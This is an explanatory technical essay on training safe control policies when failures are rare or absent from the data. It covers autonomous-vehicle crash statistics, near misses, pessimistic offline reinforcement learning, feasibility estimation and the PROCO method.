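Even a dataset that contains crashes may be hard to learn from. Liu and Feng (2024), in the published version of *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles*, argue that the main obstacle to safe self-driving is the combination of rare dangerous events and a huge number of possible situations. Roads, weather and other people's behaviour combine in so many ways that the few dangerous events in a dataset cover almost none of the dangerous combinations. They write that standard methods for unbalanced data usually handle ratios below a thousand to one, whereas in driving the ratio often exceeds a million to one.

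Their mathematical argument concerns the training signal. A neural network learns by changing its parameters in the direction that most improves its average result. That direction is called the gradient, and the learner estimates it from a batch of n samples:

estimated gradient = (Y₁ + Y₂ + … + Yₙ) / n,

where Yᵢ is the change that sample i alone would suggest. Suppose that one sample in a million comes from a dangerous situation and each batch has 1,000 samples. About 999 batches in 1,000 will contain no dangerous sample at all. As far as avoiding crashes is concerned, the network spends nearly all of its training responding to noise from ordinary driving. Then a batch with a dangerous sample arrives and pushes it in whatever direction that single example suggests.

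Liu and Feng prove a theorem about the size of this noise. If ordinary samples contribute nothing to the gradient on average, setting their contributions to zero keeps the estimate right on average and makes it no less precise. If the squared size of a sample's contribution also doesn't depend on whether the situation is dangerous, the variance of the unfiltered estimate is at least 1/ρ times that of the filtered one, where ρ is the share of dangerous samples. If ρ is one in a million, the variance is at least a million times as large, so the typical error is at least a thousand times as large.

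A tenfold drop in the share of dangerous samples makes the factor ten times larger. Liu and Feng describe this growth as exponential because they measure rarity on a logarithmic scale.

The assumptions are strong. A car learns from ordinary driving to stay in its lane and keep its distance, which also prevents crashes, so ordinary driving is unlikely to contribute exactly zero to safety. The first assumption better fits Liu and Feng's example of training simulated cars to provoke accidents in order to test other software. They expect the second to hold mainly at the start of training, when the network's parameters are still random. The problem is real, but the factor of a million is therefore idealised.

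In offline learning, filtering also fails if the log contains no dangerous samples, because setting the ordinary ones to zero leaves a gradient of zero and the network learns nothing. The theorem helps engineers who have a few crashes in a large log, but those with none have to get information about crashes elsewhere. Liu and Feng see some hope in better generalisation, since people typically learn to drive in less than a hundred hours, most of them without a serious crash.

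### The largest driverless record

Waymo has the largest record of driving without a human at the wheel, with 271.3 million miles by the end of June 2026. The company compares its driverless cars' crashes, whoever was at fault, with the number it would expect from human drivers in the same areas. It reports 841 fewer crashes with an injury, a reduction of 82 percent, which implies that about 180 occurred. It also reports 55 fewer crashes with a serious injury or a death, a reduction of 95 percent, which implies that about 3 occurred where about 58 were expected.

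An independent study of roughly 50 million earlier miles also found a large reduction in crashes, though it counted them differently. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) gives 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers.

Waymo's breakdown of the injury crashes shows how few examples there are of some types:

| Type of injury crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo's actual count |
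|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 |
| One vehicle running into the back of another | 169 | 88 |
| Pedestrian | 93 | 7 |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 |
| Cyclist | 65 | 9 |
| Motorcycle | 43 | 8 |

The fleet has plenty of rear-end crashes to study, but only seven injury crashes with pedestrians and two that involved no other road user. It has the fewest examples of the crash types where it has improved most on human drivers. Liu and Feng predicted in general terms that safer driving would make dangerous events rarer and further improvement harder to learn.

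Waymo's driving record is still too short to show its effect on deaths, as the company itself says. The 2025 national rate implies about three deaths in 271.3 million miles, although that rate includes freeways and rural roads, which the comparison excludes. If Waymo reduces fatal risk by 95 percent, as it does for the wider group of serious crashes, the expected number falls to 0.15, and there is an 86 percent chance of seeing none. The comparison also can't show how the cars handle snow, because the cities in it get very little.

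The recorded crashes may also include few serious errors by the software itself, though a fleet like this can learn a lot from them about other people's bad driving. In 41 percent of reported collisions, excluding those with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, every vehicle's speed changed by less than one mile an hour. When Waymo's total stood at 96 million miles, the newsletter Understanding AI reviewed 45 of the company's most serious recent crashes. The one most clearly Waymo's fault was a mechanical failure, in which a wheel came off.

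Outside researchers have less data than Waymo's own engineers. The files that Waymo publishes list miles, crashes and outcomes, which is enough to check the rates but not to train a policy. The engineers have detailed sensor recordings of each crash and of a much larger number of close calls. According to Waymo, its cars regularly encounter pedestrians who step out from behind parked cars and drivers who run red lights.

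### When near misses can stand in for crashes

Crashes are rarer than near misses when drivers escape most hazards, because a crash requires both a hazard and a failure to escape it. If hazards that require an emergency response occur at rate h and the response fails with probability q, crashes occur at rate hq and near misses at rate h(1 − q). If drivers escape nine times out of ten, there are nine near misses for every crash.

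Real ratios are of this order. *Behavioral Research and Practical Models of Drivers' Attention* (2021) describes a study of 2 million miles of driving that recorded 82 crashes, 761 near-crashes and 8,295 milder incidents, or about nine near-crashes per crash. SHRP 2 has only three and a half near-crashes per crash, probably in part because it counts tyre strikes as crashes.

Near misses are most useful when they begin the way a crash would. Peng, Guo and colleagues found that vehicles in real crashes typically brake harder as the impact approaches, so many crashes start much like near misses and differ mainly in timing. A recording of such a near miss shows both the approach to danger and an action that prevented the crash. Liu and Feng argue in a preprint that training on crashes alone may fail because the learner has to compare the responses that led to a crash with those that avoided one.

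Near misses are a poor guide when the driver never notices the danger. SHRP 2 defines a near-crash as a situation that requires a rapid evasive manoeuvre by someone involved. If a car passes 10 centimetres from a pedestrian, and neither the driver, the sensors nor the pedestrian detects the danger, nobody swerves or brakes and the event is likely to go unrecorded. But the same failure to notice will eventually kill someone. Sudden mechanical failures, such as a lost wheel, may also occur without any near misses beforehand.

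The number of near misses can even fall when a policy becomes more dangerous. Suppose a new policy meets the same h hazards but brakes slightly later, so its response fails 30 percent of the time instead of 10. Crashes triple from 0.1h to 0.3h, while near misses fall from 0.9h to 0.7h. An engineer who counted only near misses would conclude that the new policy was safer.

Near misses also give little information about how bad a crash would have been. Waymo lists unbelted passengers among the top causes of fatal collisions. A seat belt doesn't affect whether a car stops in time, so a learner trained only on near misses could not learn that wearing one makes a crash less deadly.

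## Can an agent stay safe if it has never seen a failure?

An agent that has never seen a failure can stay safe under some conditions, because it can avoid a danger without knowing about it. A tray robot that never leaves the corridors in its log will not fall down a staircase that the log doesn't include. Offline learning can produce this caution through pessimism, the usual remedy for overestimating the value of actions. The case for safe-only data depends on how reliably pessimism keeps an agent close to the behavior people recorded, and on how safe that behavior was.

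### How pessimism works

The simplest version counts records. If n(s, a) is the number of times the log contains action a in state s, the learner scores each action as

score = estimated value − β / √n(s, a),

where β sets the degree of caution. The square root comes from statistics: the typical error of an average of n measurements shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, so four times as many records halve the penalty. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) contrasts this with online learning, where algorithms often add a bonus for uncertainty to encourage exploration.

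Suppose a robot can go left or right. The log contains 100 records of "left", with an average value of 1. It has no record of "right", which leads to a fall. The neural network wrongly estimates the value of "right" at 1.5. Let β be 2, and count n as at least 1 to avoid dividing by zero.

| Action | Records | Estimated value | Penalty | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 100 | 1.0 | 2/√100 = 0.2 | 0.8 |
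| Right | 0 | 1.5 | 2/√1 = 2 | −0.5 |

The penalty makes the robot go left instead of going right and falling, even though no term in the calculation represents a fall.

The robot goes left only if β is above about 0.56, and even with β at 2, a wrong estimate above 2.8 would send it right. Some algorithms therefore ignore the estimate when an action has no records and assign that action the lowest possible value. *The Virtues of Pessimism in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) has a similar left-or-right example in which the unrecorded action gets −1/(1 − γ). With γ at 0.99 that is −100, the discounted total for losing a point at every step forever.

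Counting doesn't work with camera images, since no two are identical. Practical algorithms approximate it, for example by keeping the policy close to the recorded actions or by training the value estimates to be low for other actions.

Pessimism also reduces the data a guarantee requires. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025) explains that guarantees for non-pessimistic methods need data covering every policy the learner might consider, whereas a pessimistic method can compete with any single policy that the data cover well. This matters a lot for safety, because "every policy" includes the ones that crash. *On the Statistical Complexity for Offline and Low-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Structures* (2025) similarly recommends pessimism for self-driving cars, to avoid manoeuvres that are not tested enough in the logs.

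### Staying within the data for a whole trip

An agent can cause an accident even if it chooses a recorded action at every step. Suppose the hospital's log contains trips in which the tray robot rolls at full speed towards a glass door until a nurse stops it and the recording ends. A policy cloned from this log may repeat those actions, and if no nurse is there, the robot will hit the door.

A pessimistic learner can do better. The log contains no action from the last state before the stop, so the learner gives that state a very low value. The recursion for action values passes this low value back to earlier steps, and the robot learns to turn away sooner if another trip shows it turning.

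Li, Misra and colleagues (2023), in *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, named this tendency and described it mathematically. They define a cost that is 1 whenever the robot is in a state and takes an action that the data do not cover, and 0 otherwise. They prove that a sufficiently pessimistic learner approximately solves

maximise R̃(π) subject to C_μ(π) ≤ 0,

where R̃(π) is the total reward according to the log, which may be wrong, and C_μ(π) is the expected total of the new cost, with later steps counting less. This has the same form as the zero-cost safety problem, but the cost is for leaving the data instead of for causing harm. Nobody has to program the constraint, because pessimism produces it.

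The proof starts from the fact that a log fixes the rewards only for recorded steps, so many reward functions match the log but differ elsewhere. One of them subtracts a large penalty for every step outside the data. A pessimistic algorithm learns one policy that does nearly as well as any well-covered policy under every one of these reward functions, including the one with the penalty. A policy that often took steps outside the data would score very poorly under that function, so the learned policy cannot take such steps often. Li, Misra and colleagues show that several existing algorithms have this property, including a variant of MOReL, one of the methods in the Real-ORL experiments.

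### The safety guarantee and its conditions

If the data are safe, a policy that stays within them is safe too. Li, Misra and colleagues state this as a corollary: the learned policy visits only safe states with high probability, whatever rewards the log contains. It needs four conditions, along with some technical assumptions:

- The data cover only safe states.
- At least one safe policy stays within the data.
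- The algorithm is pessimistic enough.
- The dataset is large enough.

The first condition can be met even if the people or programs that produced the data acted unsafely, because engineers can delete the unsafe states afterwards. The remaining data can also include states with no safe way out, such as the moment half a second before the robot would hit the door.

The second condition fails if every recorded trip ended in an emergency stop. The learner would then have no example of a trip that could continue safely, and making it more cautious would not provide one.

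The last two conditions are matters of degree. The probability that the agent leaves the data shrinks towards zero as the pessimism and the dataset grow, but it stays above zero for any real dataset, and we can't tell from the log how much of either is enough. Li, Misra and colleagues acknowledge that the mathematics also doesn't account for the difficulty of finding the right policy by training.

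Rare accidents make the first and last conditions hard to check. In the theory, the data cover any outcome the collection process could produce, however rarely. Suppose going left causes a fall once in 1,000 attempts. There is then a 90 percent chance that the 100 records of "left" contain no fall, and the penalty on the action is only 0.2. Pessimism therefore does little to protect the robot from rare outcomes of familiar actions, although it does protect it from unfamiliar actions.

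When the conditions hold, the ethical benefit is considerable. Li, Misra and colleagues note that many people expect reinforcement learning to need examples of both success and failure. In medicine, that could mean harming some patients to learn how not to harm others. A pessimistic learner might not need the examples of failure.

### The lava gridworld

A small experiment illustrates the mechanism. An agent in a five-by-five grid has 20 steps to reach a key and should avoid lava squares. It can move forward or turn left or right. It gets 1 point for reaching the key, loses 1 for touching lava and loses 0.01 for each move that does neither.

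The dataset contains 500 attempts. In 100 of them the agent takes the best route to the key, and in the other 400 it walks into the lava, which ends the recording. Li, Misra and colleagues trained a pessimistic algorithm on these attempts with the true rewards and with three wrong versions: all zeros, random numbers, and the true rewards with their signs reversed, so that touching lava earns a point and reaching the key loses one.

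The pessimistic agent reached the key by the best route every time, for a score of 0.92. Behaviour cloning copied the most common route into the lava and scored −1.19.

The lengths of the recordings explain the result. An agent that reaches the key stays there until the 20 steps are over, so those recordings are complete. The lava recordings stop early, and the log contains no action from the point where they stop. The algorithm values that point below any possible total of rewards, and the agent can avoid it only by going to the key. The count-based penalty wasn't needed because every action in this grid has a fixed result.

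Four-fifths of the recordings are failures, so this does not show that an agent can stay safe without seeing any. The reward labels are wrong, but the early endings still mark where the agent failed. However, the same reasoning would work if a supervisor had stopped the agent one square before the lava, and the recordings would then contain no failures.

Whether the agent stays safe depends on how the log treats an early ending. If the log marks a fall as the point after which nothing more happens, the algorithm treats the fallen robot as being in a recorded state where it can remain forever, so the agent can stay within the data by falling. For this reason, Li, Misra and colleagues removed the final falling steps from their walking-robot data whenever they used wrong rewards.

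### When surviving also means doing well

The corollary guarantees safety, but a safe policy may be useless. The gridworld agent also completed its task because of what Li, Misra and colleagues call *positive data bias*. A dataset has this bias to the extent that policies that maximize the wrong rewards while staying within the data also score well on the true rewards.

The bias often comes from the length of the recordings. If they stop when a robot falls or a person intervenes, longer recordings tend to show better behavior. The bias also appears when an excellent policy produced all the data, because an agent can then stay within the data only by copying that policy. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) reports that offline algorithms trained only on expert data show the same effect in practice, making little use of the rewards and behaving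 much like behavior cloning.

The bias can also produce behaviour the designers don't want. If the longest recordings in the hospital's log showed a tray robot stuck in a corner until its battery ran out, a pessimistic learner with uninformative rewards might learn to get stuck. Li, Misra and colleagues warn that in such cases even the right rewards may not lead to the right behaviour. Relabelling the rewards does not easily fix a problem caused by the choice of recordings.

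### What 16,000 agents learned from wrong rewards

To see how common the effect is, Li, Misra and colleagues trained about 16,000 agents using five algorithms and the same three kinds of wrong reward. The tasks were simulated walking robots from D4RL and simulated manipulation. The table gives average scores for ATAC, a provably pessimistic algorithm, with 100 being roughly expert level.

| Dataset | Average in the data | Cloning | True rewards | All zeros | Random | Negated |
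|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, medium | 44 | 53 | 85 | 94 | 92 | 92 |
| Hopper, medium-replay | 15 | 27 | 102 | 66 | 77 | 48 |
| Halfcheetah, medium | 41 | 42 | 51 | 43 | 43 | 41 |
| Halfcheetah, medium-expert | 64 | 68 | 92 | 46 | 45 | 41 |

On the medium hopper data, agents trained on useless or reversed rewards beat both behavior cloning and the agent trained on the true rewards. They also stayed upright for at least 997 of the 1,000 possible steps on average, while the attempts in the data lasted 457.

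The halfcheetah gained little. Its attempts always last 1,000 steps, however badly it runs, so their length doesn't indicate quality. With wrong rewards, ATAC roughly matched cloning on the medium data and did much worse on the mixture of medium and expert data. That mixture contains both kinds of running, and the agent could have learned which was better only from the rewards.

The hopper's replay data contain many different behaviours, so an agent can stay within the data in many ways, and training with wrong rewards lowered the score considerably. But the agents did not fall much more. They still stayed upright for more than 900 steps on average, compared with 197 in the data.

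The data contain the approach to many falls, though not the last step, and the early endings show where the falls were. This weakens the results as evidence about agents that have never seen a failure.

Deleting the falling steps from the data also changed the results when the algorithms were trained with the true rewards. On hopper data from a random policy, ATAC stayed upright for 79 steps when trained on the original data and 567 when trained without the falling steps. Two other algorithms did worse after the same deletion. On expert hopper data, the average fell from 993 steps to 238 for IQL and from 907 to 18 for conservative Q-learning, which lowers the values of unrecorded actions. Li, Misra and colleagues suspect that training became unstable without any endings in the data. Whether engineers should delete recorded falls can thus depend on the algorithm, even when the data and rewards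 are otherwise the same.

Third, ATAC needed tuning. For each dataset and each kind of reward, the experimenters tried four settings for the degree of pessimism, ran the resulting policies in the simulator and kept the setting with the best true score. On the medium hopper data, they chose 100 for zero rewards and 1 for negated ones. With a real robot, those trial runs could have caused the falls that offline learning is supposed to avoid.

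The manipulation tasks gave similar results. Each of the 15 datasets had 10 attempts by a scripted controller and 100 by the same controller with added noise. On the peg-insertion task, cloning succeeded 58 percent of the time, compared with 83 to 92 percent for ATAC with wrong rewards. But Li, Misra and colleagues had changed the simulator to mark successful attempts as finished. Without that marker, every attempt would have lasted 500 steps, whether it succeeded or failed, and the data would generally have had no positive bias.

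Other researchers have since used wrong rewards to check datasets. *Listwise Reward Estimation for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2024) uses all three kinds of wrong reward, because a dataset on which they work well is a poor test of methods for learning rewards. The check would also be useful in safety research, because a good result may come more from careful data collection than from a clever algorithm.

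### Deleting every recorded violation

The most direct test of the corollary used Safety-Gymnasium, a set of simulated tasks with explicit safety costs. Li, Misra and colleagues took 16 datasets in which a simple point robot or a car has to press buttons, drive in circles, reach goals or push objects. They deleted every step with a non-zero cost and trained ATAC and PSPI, another provably pessimistic algorithm, on the rest. They compared the results with those of the best specialised safety method for each task, which was given all the data and the cost limit.

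A policy counted as safe if its total cost per run was at most 34.29. ATAC met this limit on 9 of the 16 tasks, PSPI on 6, and the best specialised method on 7. By this measure, ordinary pessimistic methods trained on data with the violations deleted did about as well as methods designed to learn from violations.

The circle tasks were the clear exception. The two algorithms incurred 2.4 to 6 times the permitted cost on them, while the specialised methods incurred 0.7 to 2.5 times. Li, Misra and colleagues think that safe behaviour is hard to learn from these datasets, since other methods also do poorly on them. Another possible reason is that deleting a violation leaves a gap in the data, which the learner has to detect. A table of counts does this automatically, but a neural network may fill the gap by generalising from the recorded steps around it.

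Even the successful policies had higher costs than the corollary predicts. The training data had no costs at all, so a policy that stayed within that data should have had a cost near zero, but the lowest average among all 32 results was about 17 per run. This is partly because the experimenters chose the policy with the highest reward among those within the cost limit, which favours policies with costs close to the limit. The experiment still supports the modest claim that pessimism on filtered data can compete with specialised methods, but it gives little support to the claim that this approach prevents violations. It also used only three training runs per setting, and Li, Misra and colleagues call the results preliminary. Xue and colleagues also study logs without unsafe samples, but they give the learner a description of the constraint in addition to the log.

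### Making the safe data part of the algorithm

Lim, Jeong and Lee (2026) object in *Safe-Support Q-Learning* that staying close to the data does "not imply safety", because the data may include unsafe states. This does not contradict the corollary, which applies only to safe data. Their method starts from a behaviour policy that they assume stays within a safe set of states. The policy need not be very good at the task, but it must vary its actions enough for the learner to find improvements.

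The method subtracts a penalty based on the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities departs from another. The resulting policy chooses actions with probability

π(a|s) ∝ π_b(a|s) × exp(Q(s, a) / λ),

where π_b is the behaviour policy and λ sets how strongly the learned policy must resemble it. An action that the behaviour policy almost never takes starts with a very low weight, and only a very high estimated value can make up for it.

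The earlier example shows how much λ matters. Suppose the behaviour policy always goes left, and the estimated values are again 1 for left and 1.5 for right. Lim and colleagues add a little randomness to keep the mathematics well defined, so suppose the probabilities become 99.5 percent for left and 0.5 percent for right. The learned policy then goes right 0.8 percent of the time with λ at 1, and 43 percent of the time with λ at 0.1. The method also changes the values that training passes back to earlier steps. With λ at 1, the value of this state is 1.003, whereas taking the maximum would give 1.5.

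Lim and colleagues tested the method on two small simulated problems. In one, FrozenLake, an agent crosses a four-by-four grid with holes in the ice and receives no penalty for falling in. Their method and ordinary Q-learning both improved on the behaviour policy, but theirs learned faster and gave lower values to states near the holes, which ordinary Q-learning overestimated.

In CartPole, the agent moves a cart to keep a pole upright. A run ends if the pole tilts more than 12 degrees, and Lim and colleagues defined anything beyond 9 degrees as unsafe. When the agent could only push left or right, their method reached the best possible performance, while most standard algorithms failed or were unstable. Among policies that lasted the full 500 steps, those from their method had the smallest maximum tilt on average. In the two most restricted settings with continuous forces, however, their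 method estimated the behaviour policy poorly and became so cautious that it performed badly. Some standard algorithms did better there by extrapolating beyond the data.

These tests are encouraging, but they cover only simple problems and partly assume what a developer would want to establish. Some versions collect new data during training with a controller that is supposed to be safe. Lim and colleagues acknowledge that a behaviour policy taken from a dataset may leave the safe set when it controls the system, so they use such a policy only to restrict learning.

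### When the safe region shrinks to nothing

Another approach uses recorded demonstrations to learn a *safe set*, a region of states that the agent may enter, and then lets the agent practise there. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Minimal Supervision*, Quessy, Richardson and East (2025) studied how many demonstrations this takes. The method needs some demonstrations that reach the goal and others that break the constraint on purpose, so that the learner can find where the region ends.

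In one task, a simulated point robot had to steer around a block to reach a goal. With fewer than 125 demonstrations, it never reached the goal because its initial policy was too unreliable, and each failed attempt made the learner's estimates worse and the safe set smaller. After 50 updates, the safe set was almost empty and the robot stayed where it started. It was safe only because it made no progress on the task, like the household robots that never touched a relevant object.

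The robot learned from poor practice attempts that moving was hopeless, when the real problem was its weak policy. Quessy and colleagues fixed this with "optimistic forgetting", which discards the latest 25 practice attempts if their results were poor. The robot could then learn from as few as 25 demonstrations.

Quessy and colleagues also compared sources of demonstrations, using 200 from each. Data from hand-written controllers let the robot learn the task faster. More varied data, from a program that had learned a range of behaviours without a specific task, produced a larger safe set after 50 practice attempts. They argue that variety makes later exploration safer because the agent knows more about what can go wrong. However, their comparison relies on maps of the learned safe set, and a larger set is safer only if its boundary is accurate.

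### What the caution costs

Pessimism cannot distinguish a harmless unrecorded action from a deadly one. Suppose that going right leads to a shortcut worth 5 points instead of a fall. The log is the same as before, so the scores are still 0.8 and −0.5, and the robot still goes left. The penalty that prevented a fall in the first case now makes the robot miss out on 4 points. An algorithm that has only this log cannot choose correctly in both cases, because its input is identical.

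Narrow data make this worse. *Generalizing Beyond Suboptimality* (2025), which applies offline learning to job scheduling, notes that a cautious learner may undervalue many useful actions because it cannot tell poor actions from untried ones. Broader data, including random schedules, help it tell them apart. Collecting such data does little harm in scheduling, where a bad choice only wastes time, but the tray robot would have to drive into patients to try every action.

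The undervalued action may be the one that prevents an accident. The hospital staff drove slowly and never had to brake hard, so the log contains no hard braking. If a child runs into the corridor, an emergency stop gets the same penalty as speeding up to 2 metres per second. If the log contains nothing like this situation, every action gets that penalty, so the penalty no longer affects the choice. The robot then takes the action with the highest estimated value, even if that estimate is wrong.

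## When does training on safe-only data produce unsafe behaviour?

A log without any violations can still teach a robot to hit a wall, because it may include states in which a collision is already unavoidable. Suppose the tray robot drives straight at a wall at 1 metre per second, in a corridor too narrow for it to turn. Its brakes can reduce its speed by at most 0.5 metres per second each second. The distance it needs to stop is

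v² / 2b = 1² / (2 × 0.5) = 1 metre,

where v is its speed and b its braking rate. When it is 0.6 metres from the wall, the robot is undamaged and has broken no rule. But even if it brakes as hard as it can, it will hit the wall about 0.7 seconds later, still moving at 0.63 metres per second. If a nurse catches it at 0.6 metres, the log shows a robot heading quickly for a wall at zero cost.

Zheng, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning with Feasibility-Guided Diffusion Model*, call a state *infeasible* if no policy can avoid a violation from there, and *feasible* if at least one can. Whether a state is feasible depends on the robot's speed as well as its position. At 0.5 metres per second the robot needs only 0.25 metres to stop, so a state 0.6 metres from the wall is feasible at that speed, but it is infeasible if the robot is moving too fast to stop in that distance.

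### The feasibility value

Let h(s) be a number that is positive if state s breaks the rule and zero or negative if it does not. The feasibility value of a state is

V(s) = the minimum over all policies of the maximum of h over all future steps.

V(s) is the worst constraint value reached from state s under the best possible policy. The feasible set contains every state with V(s) ≤ 0.

For the tray robot, let h be minus the distance to the wall in metres, so h is positive only if the robot would have gone past the wall's surface. V is then the stopping distance, here 1 metre, minus the current distance. At 0.6 metres from the wall, V is 1 − 0.6 = 0.4, so the state is infeasible. At 1.5 metres, V is −0.5, so the robot can stop with half a metre to spare.

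Zheng and colleagues prefer this feasibility value to the expected total cost. Costs cannot be negative, so a state is perfectly safe only if its expected cost is exactly zero, and a neural network's estimate rarely is. A feasibility value can be well below zero, which leaves room for estimation error.

An offline learner estimates the value from single recorded steps:

Q_h(s, a) = (1 − γ) h(s) + γ max{h(s), V(s′)},

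where V(s′) is approximately the lowest Q_h among the actions that the log contains for s′. The recursion resembles the one for rewards, but it takes a maximum instead of a sum, so a long stretch of good driving cannot cancel out a crash. Zheng and colleagues' method, FISOR, uses the result to split the problem. In feasible states the policy maximises reward with actions that keep the robot feasible, and in infeasible states it tries to keep the violation as small as possible.

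Many logs record only whether a rule was broken. Suppose h is 1 for a violation and −1 otherwise. If the robot will crash in k steps whatever it does, the recursion gives its current state a value of −1 + 2γᵏ. At ten steps a second, the robot in the example is about seven steps from the wall. With γ at 0.99, the state's value is 0.86, which correctly marks it as infeasible.

Now delete the crash from the log. Every h is −1, and the recursion gives

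(1 − γ)(−1) + γ(−1) = −1

for every recorded state, including the one 0.6 metres from the wall. FISOR then treats the whole log as feasible and pursues reward everywhere. More data of the same kind would not help. The method in *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* has an extra precaution, which is to choose more typical actions in states that it estimates to be close to a violation. With a safe-only log, it would presumably have no reason to estimate that any state is close to one.

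Even when the log includes crashes, discounting reduces the effect of distant ones. In this example, a state 69 or more steps from an unavoidable crash gets a negative value and so counts as feasible. *Monotone Viability Learning for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* presents MoViL, a method that avoids this problem by working backwards. It starts with all the states that break no rule, removes those from which no action leads to a remaining state, and repeats the removal. In a test with a simulated car steering round an obstacle, MoViL's feasible set overlapped the true one by 99.3 percent and FISOR's by 94.5 percent. FISOR's errors were all on the cautious side. Both methods had data that included collisions. With a safe-only log, MoViL would remove no states in the first round, and therefore none in any later round.

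### How to record an interrupted trip

The effect of the nurse's catch on the learner depends on how the log codes it. Suppose that in the last recorded step the robot moved 0.1 metres and earned 0.1 points, and that the network predicts 20 more points from the robot's final position because slower robots completed their trips from there. For a pessimistic learner, let the lowest possible value again be −100.

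| How the log codes the catch | Reward value of the last step | Cost value of the last step |
|---|---|---|
| Normal end of the trip | 0.1 | 0 |
| Time limit | 0.1 + 0.99 × 20 = 19.9 | About 0 |
| Failure | 0.1 | 1 |
| No recorded next state, pessimistic learner | 0.1 + 0.99 × (−100) = −98.9 | 0 |

If the log records the catch as a normal end, the robot is trained as if the trip finished without harm. It may still learn to avoid such endings because they cut off future reward. But if the designers deduct a point for every second of travel, stopping early loses fewer points, and the robot may learn to end trips this way.

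The time-limit code is the most dangerous of the four. It is correct for a trip that reached its time limit, because the robot would have carried on much as before, and MoViL accordingly records time limits separately and does not count them as violations. When a trip ends in a catch, however, the robot would have crashed if it had continued. Under this code, the learner values the final state as if the trip had continued, and it can base that value only on what happened to slower robots.

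Labelling the catch as a failure gives the learner the signal it needs, and the recursion passes that signal back to earlier steps. But the learner may become too cautious. If the nurse caught a robot that would have stopped by itself, the learner will avoid a harmless state. If no recorded trip shows the robot braking 1.5 metres from the wall, the learner may also mark that state as infeasible, although braking there would have worked.

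If the log has no next state, a pessimistic learner avoids approaching that point for the same reason that the gridworld agent avoided the lava. This works only if the software leaves the missing state blank. D4RL instead stores a placeholder after a robot falls, which is partly why Li, Misra and colleagues deleted the falling steps. A program that treated the placeholder as a real position would learn that the robot had jumped there.

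All of this follows from the equations. Neither Li, Misra and colleagues nor Xue and colleagues compared the four codings in an experiment.

### What happened on 17 tasks without violations

Xue and colleagues tested existing methods on safe-only data, which they made by deleting the unsafe data from datasets for 17 simulated Safety-Gymnasium tasks. Twelve are navigation tasks that Li, Misra and colleagues also used, such as pressing buttons while avoiding hazards. In the other five, a walking or swimming robot should move quickly without exceeding a speed limit. A policy counted as safe if its average total cost per run was at most 10, so it could still break the rule for up to ten steps per run on average.

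Xue and colleagues tested behaviour cloning and the offline safety methods FISOR, LSPC and CAPS. LSPC trains a generative model to produce safe actions, then searches among them for the most rewarding. CAPS proposes several actions at each step and picks a rewarding one that fits the cost limit. Xue and colleagues then combined each of the three safety methods with their own remedy, PROCO. In the table, a reward of 0 matches the worst run in the data and 1 matches the best.

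| Method | Safe tasks | Average cost per run | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 0 of 17 | 44 | 0.36 |
| FISOR | 0 of 17 | 107 | 0.50 |
| CAPS | 1 of 17 | 50 | 0.38 |
| LSPC | 2 of 17 | 70 | 0.38 |
| FISOR with PROCO | 15 of 17 | 6 | 0.14 |
| CAPS with PROCO | 12 of 17 | 7 | 0.11 |
| LSPC with PROCO | 8 of 17 | 14 | 0.19 |

Without PROCO, all three safety methods had higher average costs than plain imitation, and FISOR's was more than twice as high. The calculation with h at −1 predicts this result. When every state looks feasible, FISOR maximises reward, and Xue and colleagues found that this led it outside the data and caused violations.

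FISOR does far better when the data include violations. Zheng and colleagues report that it was safe on every task they tested, and in the MoViL experiments it was safe on 16 of 17 tasks, while LSPC was safe on 9. Those experiments used the same cost limit of 10 but different tasks, so the figures don't show exactly how much the deletion mattered.

The deleted violations came from policies that often broke the rules, so many of the remaining states were on the way to a violation. The same would be true of a log where nurses kept catching the robot. A log from staff who drove slowly and stayed well clear of walls would contain far fewer infeasible states, and I'd expect training on it to go less badly.

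### How PROCO supplies the missing violations

PROCO combines a safety rule in words with a learned *dynamics model*, which predicts the next state from the current state and action. It works as follows:

1. A language model, OpenAI's o4-mini in the main experiments, reads the rule and writes a short program that labels states as safe or unsafe. The prompt asks for a program slightly stricter than the rule.
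2. The program has to flag all of 100 unsafe transitions kept back for this purpose, and between 10 and 30 percent of the safe data. If it doesn't, the language model receives the results and tries again, up to ten times.
3. Seven neural networks learn from the safe log to predict the next state, and the best five form the dynamics model. Starting from recorded states, PROCO simulates one step of the current policy with some random noise in the action. The simulated step counts as unsafe if any of the five predictions breaks the stricter rule.
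4. The unsafe simulated steps join the log for estimating feasibility. The reward estimates and the policy's choice of actions still come only from recorded steps.

In one task, a robot must not come within 0.3 metres of a hazard or touch a pillar. The language model's first program flagged only 2 percent of the safe data. Its second program treated anything within 0.6 metres of a hazard or 0.75 metres of a pillar as unsafe, and flagged 40 percent. The third reduced these distances to 0.45 and 0.6 metres.

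The tray robot shows why the stricter rule matters. It moves at most 0.1 metres in one simulated step of a tenth of a second, so a step from 0.65 metres away does not reach the wall. But if the program treats anything within 0.6 metres of the wall as unsafe, that step counts as a violation, and the recursion passes the warning back to earlier steps in the recorded approach. Under this rule, however, the robot has to start braking 1.6 metres from the wall instead of 1 metre. It also has to stay at least 0.6 metres away when moving at 0.2 metres per second, even though it could then stop in 4 centimetres.

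Longer simulations would need a smaller margin, but the model's errors build up. When Xue and colleagues simulated five steps instead of one, the average cost for FISOR with PROCO rose from 6 to 44. The increase came from the navigation tasks, where the dynamics are harder to learn. The average cost was 13 when they only relabelled the log with the stricter program, and 15 when they ran simulations but didn't request a stricter program.

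### What the remedy costs

PROCO improved safety but greatly reduced reward. FISOR's average reward fell from 0.50 to 0.14, LSPC's from 0.38 to 0.19 and CAPS's from 0.38 to 0.11. On 7 of the 15 tasks where FISOR with PROCO was safe, its reward was below 0.1, so the robot was safe partly because it achieved little. The tradeoff was much better for two of the walking robots, which kept rewards of about 0.5 with no violations.

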